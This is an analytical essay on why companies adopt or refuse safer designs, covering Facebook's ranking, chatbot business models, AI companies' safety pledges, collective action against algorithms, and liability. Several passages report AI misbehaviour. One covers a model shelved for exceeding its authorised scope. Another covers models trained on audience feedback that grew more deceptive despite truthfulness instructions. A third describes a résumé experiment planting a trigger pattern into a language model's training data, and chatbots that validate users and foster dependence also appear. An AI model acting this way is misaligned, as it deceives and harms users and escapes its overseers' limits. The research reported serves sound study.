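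Facebook measured its success with a points system. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

In an invented example that ignores the multipliers, a photo of a new baby gets 100 likes and 4 long comments, so it scores 100 + (4 × 30) = 220 points. A political post gets 20 likes, 30 angry reactions and 15 long comments, most of them insults, so it scores 20 + (30 × 5) + (15 × 30) = 620 points. Long comments earn the same points whether they insult or congratulate, so a post that starts a fight can score as more meaningful than one that pleases everybody.

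As Facebook had predicted, people spent less time on the platform. But in tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. Posts from close friends and relatives were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. Still, many users told the company's researchers that summer that their feeds had got worse.

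That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its ranking was rewarding divisive posts. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. His staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and concluded that the ranking's heavy weighting of reshares amplified angry voices, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

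Two of the company's researchers heard something similar from political parties in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. Experiments with browser extensions can't detect this kind of effect.

Some of this testimony came from people with an interest in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party that attacks its opponents may want to blame an algorithm. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) provides some outside support, citing a report by the tracking company NewsWhip which found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions,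 some of which had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to a broader claim, but the researchers had said only that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material.

### The fixes Facebook adopted, delayed and declined

One part of the new ranking, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A reader could therefore see a post partly because strangers were likely to argue about it. In early tests, weakening this part for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

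Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but doubted that the company could apply it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote.

Stepanov's memo is strong evidence for the incentive argument. The fix had reduced harm in tests, and the person with the power to adopt it set a condition based on engagement. That condition was consistent with another decision that year, when Facebook chose the weaker of two demotions for posts that users called bad for the world. But Facebook had accepted the change for civic and health posts and in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In August 2021, after heavy criticism over how protesters had used the platform before the Capitol riot that January, the company said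 it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company now felt that the downsides of relying on engagement for such content outweighed the benefits.

Facebook's handling of emoji reactions suggests that cost is not the only reason companies delay safer designs. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used internal documents to trace the weight Facebook gave the "angry" reaction.

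| Date | Weight of "angry" (a like = 1) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Facebook gives all five new reactions the same high weight; a member of staff warns that this could favour controversial posts |
| 2018 | 4 | First reduction, again for all five |
| 2019 | 4 | Data scientists link angry reactions to misinformation and toxic posts; the company drops a plan for lower weights at the last minute |
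| 2020 | 1.5 | Research finds that users dislike getting angry reactions to their posts |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" rise to 2 |

After the final cut to the weight of angry reactions, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. This was partly because angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts and made up little of the engagement on Facebook. In 2020, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at 5 points each, angry reactions would have contributed about 2 billion points a week, against 55 billion from "love" and 63 billion from "like".

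The fix cost the company nothing measurable, yet the company took three years to adopt it in full. The recorded reason for the 2019 veto was caution, not revenue. A member of staff wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Employees had argued about whether anger might be valuable, for example in protests against corrupt governments. Reluctance to decide which emotions count may have delayed the fix as much as fear of losing engagement did.

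Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the newspaper presented a mistake as deliberate, because Facebook had raised the weight of every new reaction and had not intended to boost anger. This seems right for 2017, since the company often gave new features high weights so that people would use them. The defence is weaker for the period after 2019, when the company's own data scientists had confirmed the problem.

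Some failures were plainly technical. Facebook demoted posts that its models classified as harmful by cutting their scores, in some cases by half. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. A post with that score could lose half of it and still appear at the top of a feed. The company had already decided to demote these posts, so this error fits the accident view.

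Facebook disputed the motives that these reports implied. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's vice president of global affairs, denied that it did research and then ignored inconvenient findings. He wrote that some proposals have disadvantages that outweigh their benefits, and that the newspaper had picked quotations to make hard questions look easy. Outsiders can't tell from a rejection alone why Facebook rejected a proposal, and they don't know how many of its staff's proposed fixes it adopted. But Clegg did not discuss Stepanov's memo, which gives a reason for one decision.

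### Messages about compulsive use

More internal documents became public at a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, in which a jury found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Google had negligently harmed a young user. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, quoted evidence in which an employee of Instagram, also owned by Meta, wrote "We're basically pushers" and said people were bingeing on Instagram so much that they could no longer feel the reward. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, highlighted a 2015 internal review that found 4 million children on Instagram, although Meta says it doesn't allow users under 13.

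Meta said it disagreed with the verdict, and Zuckerberg told the court that Instagram was "a good thing that has value in people's lives". The plaintiff's lawyers chose these messages, and one employee's blunt remark does not establish what the company's leaders believed. The messages are better evidence that staff knew about compulsive use than that executives turned down a fix. Stepanov's memo is more informative about whether executives turned down a fix, because it ties a named proposal to a condition.

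Facebook's staff worried that people would leave an app that was bad for them, which gave the company a selfish reason to improve it. That reason doesn't apply to compulsive use, because a person who can't stop using an app doesn't leave. The plaintiff testified that she was on Instagram all day, every day, and could not be without it. When the harm is compulsive use, concern about keeping users may discourage a company from fixing it.

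### Costly measures that companies took anyway

Facebook (2018) told investors that it had reduced the time people spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. According to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018), this was about 5% of all time on Facebook. With 1.4 billion daily users, that is about two minutes per person each day. When critics accused the company of putting profit first in 2021, Zuckerberg replied that it had changed its ranking in 2018 knowing that people would spend less time on the service, Wagner (2021) reported for Bloomberg.

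The Facebook case is evidence that companies sometimes give up use for the sake of users, but it is weaker evidence that they give up profit. Daily users rose slightly, from 1.37 billion, over the quarter in which time spent fell. Facebook's staff also suspected that professional video was one cause of the decline in posting and commenting, and Zuckerberg told users that he expected the 2018 change to be good for the business in the long run. The company gave up some of one proxy, time, to protect others that it thought mattered more to its future. Zuckerberg's concern for well-being may still have been sincere, but we can't tell from this case what he would have done if it had conflicted with the company's interests.

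Advertisers can also make a harmful design expensive. Facebook argued in *Extremism is bad for our business* (2021) that extremist and polarising content drives away both users and advertisers, and cited a 2020 advertiser boycott. This incentive was not strong enough to prevent years of internal argument at Facebook over how much weight to give an angry reaction. Advertisers care about what appears beside their names and what newspapers say about a platform, but they have less reason to notice that a ranking formula has made a Polish party nastier.

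Staff are another source of pressure. At Facebook, employees found most of the problems described here and proposed the fixes. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a forum post about AI companies, explains why employees' concern may still change little. A company may end up favouring job candidates who sincerely think the risk is low. An employee who objects may also expect the company to hire a replacement to do the work. If so, one employee's objection achieves nothing, even if all the others privately agree.

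The post offers these only as possibilities. In a comment below it, someone who appears to work at OpenAI confirms some of them and doubts others. The commenter guesses that selective hiring is real, that many people worried about catastrophic risk refuse to join, and that those who do join often leave because of stress. But the commenter says the company rarely fires people for that concern and doesn't hide much information from its staff. The commenter also says safety projects get far more support if they improve the model or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. If that is right, employees can most easily move a company towards fixes it already had some reason to want.

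In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its latest flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the launch presumably cost OpenAI money, though nobody outside the company knows how much, and OpenAI may still release the model later.

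OpenAI also had its own reasons to fear this fault, because a model that exceeds its instructions can harm the customer paying for it and expose its maker to blame. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this was a failure of direct alignment. The decision shows that OpenAI would delay a model it could not rely on, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that worked as intended and harmed somebody else.

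### When a willing company would lose customers to its rivals

Competition can prevent a company from adopting a fix it is willing to pay for, by making the fix more expensive for a company that acts alone.

Suppose two companies have 100 users each and earn $10 a month from every user. A safer feed would cut earnings to $9.90 per user. If both companies adopt it, each earns $990 instead of $1,000, a loss of 1%. If only one does, 15 of its users move to its rival's livelier feed. The safer company then earns 85 × $9.90 = $841.50, a loss of nearly 16%, while its rival earns $1,150. A company willing to give up $50 a month to reduce the harm would therefore adopt the safer feed if its rival did too, but not alone.

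The numbers are invented, but the mechanism also works without anyone deciding to cause harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and then checked what else had changed. "Moloch" is a nickname for competition that leaves everybody worse off. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Other language models, playing customers, voters and readers, chose between competing versions, and El and Zou trained the writing models on this feedback.

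| Task | Gain for the model | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
| Elections | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3%; populist rhetoric up 12.5% |
| Social media | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour up 16.3% |

The models became more deceptive even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. The instruction in the prompt competed with training that rewarded whatever the audience picked, much as Facebook's demotions competed with a score that had no upper limit.

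Several features of the experiment limit how far it applies to real markets. The rises are relative, so the largest may start from a small base. The audiences were simulated, and language models may be easier to fool than people, or fooled by different things. Simulated customers also never receive the product. A real shopper who finds that a pitch was false can return the item, complain or avoid the seller, which gives honest companies some protection. The experiment is therefore closest to markets, and perhaps elections, in which people can't check a claim or never deal with the same seller again.

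Rivals can also make a company behave better. If users notice a harm and dislike it, a competitor who removes it will win them over. Whether competition helps or hurts therefore depends on what makes users switch. In the two-feed example, competition hurts because users prefer the livelier feed, while the harm falls on others or takes a form that users don't recognise.

### Advertising, subscriptions and emotional support

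Chatbot users can see an advertisement and may leave because of it, but they may welcome a chatbot's flattery. Until recently most chatbot companies relied on subscriptions, and some now sell advertising too. Many people hope that a company will serve its users better when they pay for the product than when advertisers do.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, built a model of this choice. Each time a person without a subscription asks a question, the company decides whether to put an ad in the answer. An ad brings in money at once if the person reads the answer. An answer without one brings in nothing, but it makes the person more likely to come back and, eventually, to subscribe. Let R be the revenue from an ad that someone sees, P the probability that the person reads the answer with the ad, and β a number below 1 that discounts the future.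 Let W be the company's expected future earnings from that person after each kind of answer. The advantage of showing the ad is

Δ = R × P + β(W_ad − W_free)

and the company shows it if Δ is zero or more.

In a hypothetical example, an ad is worth 2 cents and the person reads half of such answers, so the first term is 1 cent. The ad lowers the person's expected future value from 30 cents to 28.5. If β is 0.95, the second term is −1.425 cents and Δ is −0.425 cents, so a company that looks ahead leaves the ad out. If the ad is worth 4 cents, Δ is 0.575 cents and the company shows it. A company that cared only about today's revenue would show the ad in both cases.

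Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 users over 20 periods. Showing ads all the time brought in money early but drove users away and slowed subscriptions. A policy that weighed both effects did at least as well as any fixed rule in all eight market conditions tested. It still showed ads sometimes, because an ad-free answer is a poor investment when the answer is expensive to produce or the ad would have been very profitable.

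In the model, stronger rivals lead the company to show fewer ads. When rivals improve, fewer people stay to read an answer with an ad, so R × P falls. The result also depends on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that better rivals increase, or at least do not reduce, the long-run advantage of answers without ads. This is plausible where good experiences make people loyal. But if rivals are so attractive that users will soon leave anyway, a company might prefer to take the advertising money while it can.

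### When revenue and welfare favour the same design

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues ask when the company's most profitable design would also be the best one for the company and its users together. They add the user's benefit from each answer to the company's payoff and compare the two policies. Let U be the largest benefit or loss that a user could get from one answer, and ε the larger of U and the biggest difference between welfare and company profit in one period of a subscription. The two policies are certain to agree if

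|Δ| > 2U + (2β ÷ (1 − β)) × ε

If one choice is much more profitable, adding the user's interests to the calculation can't change the decision. Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreement can arise only when the company is nearly indifferent between the options.

What counts as "close to indifferent" depends heavily on β. At 0.95, the value they use in their simulations, 2β ÷ (1 − β) is 38. If ε equals U, the company's advantage from one choice has to be more than 40 times the largest amount a user could gain or lose from a single answer. If U is 1 cent, the advantage has to be more than 40 cents, but in the invented example it was less than 1 cent. Below this level the two policies may still agree, but the result doesn't guarantee it. The "close to indifferent" range could therefore include most ordinary answers. The condition also covers only the company and its user, so meeting it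 doesn't show that a design is good for anybody else.

The model is also inadequate if the answers themselves cause the harm. In the model, every answer without an ad adds to a person's good experience, which makes her stay. The model cannot represent someone who stays because she has become dependent.

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who were already using general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Over six months, smaller groups also kept diaries for four weeks, joined group discussions or gave a final interview. Most participants had started with practical tasks, such as work or school assignments, and moved on to personal matters without quite noticing. One realised this only when they wondered why a conversation with the chatbot had been so upsetting.

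Many participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study had turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get other help. One had stopped going to therapy partly because of the cost, and another could not afford $200, or even the reduced price an online therapy service had offered. Participants valued a listener who was always available and did not judge them. They also described becoming dependent on the chatbot and having it confirm only their own side of an argument. Many knew about these risks and carried on. Vecchione and colleagues blame this partly on design features, such as automatic validation and the lack of anything that helps people stop, and partly on the shortage of care.

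A study of eighteen volunteers can't show how common such dependence is, and Vecchione and colleagues did not compare chatbots with different business models. Their claim that companies optimise these systems for engagement comes from other research. Subscriptions complicate that claim, because when a customer pays a flat $20 a month, every extra message uses computing power the company must pay for and brings in no extra revenue. The company doesn't profit from long conversations as a platform with ads does, and in that respect subscriptions improve its incentives.

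A subscription company profits when customers renew, and a person who relies on a chatbot for comfort is likely to renew. The company therefore has a reason to build attachment even when it has no reason to prolong conversations. It has an equally good reason to make the product useful, and it may not be able to tell from its revenue whether customers are renewing out of attachment or because the product helps them. Charging users removes the advertiser but doesn't ensure that the company wants what is good for users.

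### Voluntary pledges

When competition gives companies a reason to refuse a fix, they might promise in advance to adopt it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

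Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the pause may do little to reduce the danger and may leave less careful companies in the lead. This is the same problem as with the two feeds. The argument can be sincere, but any company in the race can make it, including one that never meant to pause. Whether or not Anthropic was sincere, the pledge did not hold in the situation where it was most needed, because a pause costs a developer most when it has no lead.

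Companies should find it easier to keep a promise they make together. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

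The example of the two feeds shows why enforcement matters. Suppose both companies promise to use the safer feed, and each values the reduction in harm at $50 a month. Keeping the promise is worth $1,040 to a company ($990 in revenue plus the $50), but breaking it while its rival complies is worth $1,150, or $110 more. A fine above $110 would be enough to stop them. So would bad publicity that cost them more than that, provided someone could detect the breach.

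This gives the accord's auditor some importance. Public reports of breaches could make them costly even without a court, but customers and rivals would not learn of breaches reported only to the company's board. In early October 2026 the accord was a week old, so nobody could yet know how the companies would treat it when compliance became expensive.

### When a company is likely to refuse

A simple condition brings these cases together. Let c be what a fix costs the company, r the losses of its own that the fix prevents, such as lost users, advertisers or lawsuits, and h the harm that it prevents to others. As in the earlier example of the feed, let k be the value the company puts on a dollar of other people's harm. It will adopt the fix if

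r + k × h > c

In the strict form of the incentive argument, r and k are both zero, so a company rejects any safer design that costs it money. Neither assumption fits the record well. Facebook cut back viral videos because it feared losing users, and OpenAI held back a model whose faults could have hurt its own business. Facebook also weakened downstream MSI for health information before it had shown that doing so everywhere would cost it nothing.

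A company acts on estimates, including of what a safer design will cost, and these can be wrong. Removing the weight on angry reactions turned out to cost Facebook almost nothing, but nobody there knew that until the company had done it. A regulator or researcher who measures the cost of a fix can sometimes get it adopted without changing anyone's incentives, but only if the cost is in fact low.

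Companies are most likely to refuse a safer design when the loss quickly shows up in a number that executives watch, while the harm falls on people who have no business to withdraw or can't easily stop using the product. Rivals who don't adopt the fix raise c further. There is also a limit to r because, as the forum post on AI companies points out, a company can't lose more than it is worth. A harm ten times as large as the company's value is therefore no worse for its owners than one that bankrupts it. For harms on that scale, a company's restraint depends almost entirely on k, which outsiders can't reliably measure.

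## What affected people can do without the deployer's consent

A company can ignore people who aren't customers and so can't boycott it, but its system may still depend on data about them and where they live. They can change how the system behaves by changing that data, whether or not the company agrees. Uber drivers have done this by logging out of the app together. The system detects a shortage of drivers and raises fares, and the drivers log back in to take the better-paid rides.

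Kulynych and colleagues call such tactics protective optimisation technologies, or POTs. These tactics challenge the fourth premise of the incentive argument, that the deployer decides whether to reduce a harm. But the deployer still controls the system and can respond to them.

### A problem with two levels

A protective optimisation technology (POT) may remove a harm or reduce it. If it can do neither, it may shift the harm to a place where it does less damage, or expose the harm. Kulynych and colleagues argue that a company that takes steps to defeat a POT reveals how much it relies on its power over the people affected. They also think these people are better placed than the company to judge what would help them, because they experience the harm.

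One person can carry out some of these tactics. Pokémon Go players, for example, edited the public map from which the game took its data so that more creatures would appear near them. Others need many people. The browser extension AdNauseam clicks on every advertisement its user is shown, which fills the advertising network's records with false information, but a few users would have little effect on the network.

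Let x be the inputs the system would normally receive and x′ the inputs after people have changed some of them. C is the cost of the changes, and B_pot is the benefit to the people the POT is meant to help. They want to

minimise C(x → x′) and maximise B_pot(θ′)

where θ′ = arg max U(x′; θ)

The second line makes the problem hard because the affected people cannot choose the system's settings, θ′. They can only choose inputs, knowing that the system will then use whatever settings give the deployer the largest gain, U. A good POT is a change to the inputs that takes few resources and makes the deployer's best response less harmful.

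### Slowing traffic in Leonia

Leonia is a New Jersey town near a bridge into New York City. When the highway was busy, Waze sent drivers through the town, filling its streets at rush hour. Leonia briefly closed its streets to non-local traffic, but this turned out to be illegal.

Kulynych and colleagues calculated which streets the town could slow down instead, for example with lower speed limits, stop signs or speed bumps. They didn't know how Waze chose its routes, so they assumed it would send drivers through Leonia whenever that was faster than the highway. To keep them out, the town has to make every route between the two highway ramps at least as slow as the highway. Among the sets of streets that would achieve this, their program picks the one with the smallest total length, because changes to longer roads are likely to disturb residents more.

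Suppose drivers can cut through a town by taking either Elm Street, which takes 2 minutes, or Oak Street, which takes 3, and then Main Street, which takes another 2. The two routes take 4 and 5 minutes, while the highway takes 5.5. The town can increase the travel time on any street by up to 75%. If it slows only Elm Street, drivers will use Oak Street. But if it slows Main Street from 2 minutes to 3.5, the routes take 5.5 and 6.5 minutes, and neither is faster than the highway. However, anyone in town who drives the length of Main Street also loses a minute and a half.

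On a map of the real Leonia, with 251 junctions, driving through the town normally takes 4 minutes. Waze therefore starts to send drivers there when the same trip by highway takes longer, which happens when the average highway speed falls below about 31 mph. If Leonia could slow the chosen streets by up to 25%, that threshold would drop to about 26 mph. With slowdowns of up to 75%, it would drop to 19 mph. In Lieusaint, a larger town in France, slowdowns of up to 75% lowered the threshold from 16 mph to about 10 mph.

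Kulynych and colleagues measured how much the measures would delay residents travelling between any two points in town, on average. The delay was much longer when the town could slow streets by up to 75% than when the limit was lower, and it was longer in Lieusaint than in Leonia. Residents would also be delayed when the highway was clear, unless the town could switch the measures off. If traffic on the highway came to a halt, Waze would send drivers through the town anyway.

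These results come from maps and estimated travel times, since no town tried the plan. Researchers have also proposed keeping Waze out of towns with simulated devices that report a false traffic jam, but Waze could defeat this by learning to recognise the devices. Speed bumps avoid this weakness because they actually slow traffic, so more accurate data would only make Waze avoid the street more reliably.

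If a town slows its streets to deter traffic sent by Waze, some drivers may stay on the highway. But Kulynych and colleagues think Waze would probably send others through different places, which would move the harm rather than remove it. If the next town then slowed its streets too, both towns could have slower streets while the traffic moved on to a third.

### Repaying loans to change a credit model

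When a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, the bank never finds out that it was wrong. The second POT that Kulynych and colleagues designed would supply some of the missing evidence. Volunteers take out and repay loans that the bank is willing to approve. When the bank retrains its credit-scoring model on the new records, the model should become less likely to wrongly refuse similar people.

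The simulation used 1,000 German loan records, 800 of them to train the bank's model. The volunteers' loans were meant to help applicants with little money in their accounts whom the model had wrongly refused. To choose these loans, a program added each possible loan to the data in turn, retrained the model and checked how its errors changed. It also penalised changes to the model's other decisions.

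Ten repaid loans, 1.25% of the training data, reduced wrongful refusals in the target group by nine. The reduction was seven when other people also took out loans before the bank retrained its model. Wrongful refusals of other applicants did not change on average.

But the model also approved more people who would not repay. These errors rose sharply with the seventh added loan, which began to change how the model treated the purpose of a loan. The bank would lose money on these approvals and might respond in ways that hurt borrowers. Borrowers might not benefit from easier credit either. Kulynych and colleagues warn of "predatory inclusion", in which poorer people get access to expensive loans that leave them worse off in the long run.

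The plan is also demanding for the volunteers, who need data similar to the bank's, enough members with the right backgrounds, and money to repay the loans. The people who most need the change cannot make it themselves, because the bank has to approve every loan the plan uses.

### How small a group can be

Ten loans had a visible effect partly because the bank's model learned from only 800. Large platforms have far more data, so one person's changes usually make no difference. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studied how many people would have to coordinate to have an effect. The researchers trained a language model on 25,000 résumés from a freelancing platform to predict each person's skills, such as web development or database administration.

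In one experiment, members of a group inserted an unusual dash after every 20 words of their résumés and changed each résumé's recorded skill to one the group had chosen. A model trained on this data then predicted that skill for new résumés that contained the dash. Hardly anyone else used the dash, so the data contained little evidence against linking it to the chosen skill. This worked consistently with fewer than 125 altered résumés, less than 0.5% of the training data.

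People often can't change the labels in a company's data. When the group could alter only the text of résumés from people who already had the chosen skill, it had to alter about 10% of those résumés to get the model to include the skill in its predictions. That was between 1% and 5% of all the training data, depending on the skill. Even then, the model did not consistently rank the skill first.

More training made the model easier to influence, because it learned rare patterns more reliably. But the platform in these experiments did not defend itself, and a company that noticed the dash could delete it from every résumé before training. The trick would also work for people who lack the skill, which would harm employers and the freelancers who have the skill.

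Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested a less disruptive tactic in which fans of a little-known musician each add one of the musician's songs to an existing playlist. The song's position matters because streaming services learn from playlists which songs tend to follow each other. If fans put it directly after a song that appears in few other playlists, the system has little other evidence about what should come next, and a single addition can be enough to make it recommend the musician's song.

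One simulation used a million Spotify playlists and a public version of the recommendation model used by Deezer, a streaming service. Fans who added a song to as few as 60 playlists could get it recommended up to 25 times as often as its share of the playlists would suggest. At that maximum, a song added to 0.01% of playlists would be recommended for 0.25% of playlists. Putting the song at the same position in every playlist had almost no effect.

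The fans' tactic had little effect on the quality of recommendations, and no particular rival artist lost out. Even when fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the recommendations of their song replaced a song the listener would have wanted. The service therefore has little reason to resist. But fans of a famous artist could use the same tactic, and most recommendations already go to a small minority of artists.

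### Drivers who decline low-paying orders

A campaign among drivers for DoorDash, an American food delivery company, shows how hard it can be to keep a group together. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) reports that nearly a third of DoorDash orders paid drivers less than their basic expenses. In 2019, two drivers started #DeclineNow, which asked drivers to refuse any order that paid less than $7. They believed that when a driver declined an order, DoorDash offered it to another driver for slightly more, such as an extra 25 cents. If they were right, a driver who declined an order raised the pay for the next driver who was offered it.

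Sigg and colleagues modelled the campaign, in which a typical low-paying order starts at $4. Sixty orders arrive each hour and each takes half an hour to deliver, so 30 drivers are enough to handle them. If there are no more than 30 drivers, the platform has no others available, so it keeps raising its offer until a member of the campaign accepts at $7. Members then earn $6 an hour more than other drivers.

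With more drivers, the campaign can hurt its own members. The platform offers each order to a random idle driver, and drivers outside the campaign accept any price. It takes 12 refusals to raise the pay from $4 to $7, so a member gets the order only if the platform picks members 13 times in a row. If half of the idle drivers are members, the chance of this is

(1/2)¹³ = 1/8,192

Almost every order goes to a non-member, who earns about 25 cents more than usual because of drivers who got nothing. Even if 90% of idle drivers are members, members get only a quarter of the orders, and non-members take the rest at an average of $5.14.

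Economists call this free-riding. Hardt and colleagues describe when it stops people from joining a group. Let S be the benefit of the group's action to each member, c the cost of joining and γ the share of the benefit that outsiders also receive. Joining is worthwhile if

S − c > γS

which means that S must be greater than c / (1 − γ). If joining costs $1 and outsiders receive 80% of the benefit, nobody gains by joining until the benefit is above $5.

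In Sigg and colleagues' model, drivers as a whole always earn more with the campaign than without it. Sigg and colleagues suggest that members work in shifts, so that fewer of them compete for orders at the same time. In simulations, shifts helped large groups most. Joining also paid off more when the platform offered each order only to nearby drivers. This fits what Cameron said in an interview for Marketplace's *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay*, that the campaign can work, particularly in very small areas.

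Nobody has measured what the campaign did to drivers' real pay. The model assumes that DoorDash keeps raising its offers by a fixed rule and that customers order as much as before. DoorDash could change that rule if the campaign became expensive, so the drivers' gains are less secure than the model suggests.

### When a protest raises engagement

Some protests may benefit the platform. Readers on TikTok have organised to engage with posts about marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses such posts. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) analyses how such a campaign affects the platform and its users.

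In one model of a recommendation platform, most users like popular items and a minority like niche ones. The platform cannot try every item on every user, so it learns only the strongest patterns in their behaviour. It can miss the minority's tastes entirely and recommend popular items to everyone. Some majority users then deliberately engage with a niche item more than they otherwise would. If they do this enough, the platform starts recommending the item to the people who like it. If they do it too much, the platform wrongly classifies them as niche fans too. Between these limits, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones.

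Fedorova and colleagues show that a platform that maximises engagement also gains, because the campaign adds engagement. A company has no reason to block such a protest, but it also has less reason to fix the underlying problem, since its users are correcting its recommendations for free and giving it more activity to sell to advertisers.

They also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a website for readers. Recommendations for people with niche tastes improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, the campaign included 80% of the readers mainly interested in the most popular books, a far larger share than the music fans needed. Recruiting that many people would be difficult, although some already act this way on their own. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw.

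### Arms races and harm to bystanders

Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that POTs could lead to an arms race, in which the people with the most knowledge and resources deploy the most effective tools. They reply that designers should build POTs to help less powerful people respond. That aim is sensible but hard to build into a tactic that anybody can copy. Some tactics also set workers against each other. For example, drivers for Amazon's delivery service, Flex, hung phones in trees to gain an advantage in getting orders that depended on location.

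The company usually has the most resources. It can see far more of the data than any group of users, and it can test defences before adopting them. Kulynych and colleagues also admit that some systems track people through so many channels that a POT would have to create a complete artificial double of each person. They argue that even a POT that fails can be useful by making an injustice visible. That helps only if someone with power over the company, such as a regulator or its customers, is paying attention.

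*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that two groups acting on the same system could unintentionally interfere with each other. *Sync or Sink* (2025) tested what happens when members of a group do not follow the plan exactly, and concluded that organisers may sometimes do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit more people.

A more basic problem is that these actions can harm third parties. When Uber drivers log out to raise fares, passengers pay more. Slower streets in Leonia could send traffic to neighbouring towns, and the credit plan leads the bank to make more bad loans. In the formula for a POT, B_pot covers only the people the POT is designed to help, so the group can create externalities just as the deployer does. The credit plan partly avoids this by penalising changes to other decisions, and Kulynych and colleagues suggest that its users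 could adjust that penalty to control the side effects. They also point out that shifting a harm can be worthwhile if it does less damage elsewhere, though the people who would bear it have no more say in that judgement than Leonia's residents had in Waze's routes.

Companies may say that POTs are a way to game their systems. Kulynych and colleagues reply that they mean POTs for people who suffer injustice and have few other ways to respond. That is a reason to judge a POT by its purpose and effects, but a particular tactic may still be illegal. Leonia could not lawfully close its streets to outsiders, though towns routinely install speed bumps. Taking out a loan and repaying it is lawful, but a volunteer who lied to the bank about the loan's purpose could be committing fraud.

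Finally, POTs leave the work to people who are already being harmed. Residents have to put up with slower streets, and drivers have to turn down paid work. Kulynych and colleagues present POTs as a response when regulation and other forms of accountability are missing. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) describes collective action as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices. An existing public body can make a POT much easier to carry out. Leonia's council could slow the streets for everyone at once, whereas the DoorDash drivers had to persuade one another to turn down each order.

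## Making deployers pay: liability and taxes

People harmed by a system can sue its deployer, and governments can sue or tax the deployer. A deployer that has to pay for harm has a reason to reduce it, like the company in the earlier invented feed example.

That company always paid, and its bill always equalled the harm. Courts can't guarantee either.

### What a charge for harm has to get right

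Suppose a design does harm worth h, and there is a probability p that the company will have to pay for it. If it pays D when caught, it expects to pay p × D. This equals the harm only if

D = h / p

If one injured person in ten sues and wins, and each winner receives exactly what she lost, the company pays for a tenth of the harm. For it to pay for all the harm, each winner would have to receive ten times her loss. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) gave this as the economic reason for courts to award more than compensation.

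Proving cause is harder. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers who use a feed, 100 would have become depressed anyway and another 20 become depressed because of the feed, but nobody can tell which 20. Each of the 120 therefore has a one in six chance of having been harmed by it. A court that requires each of them to show that the feed was more likely than not the cause would reject every claim, and the company would pay nothing. If sympathetic juries compensated all 120, the company would pay for six times the harm it did.

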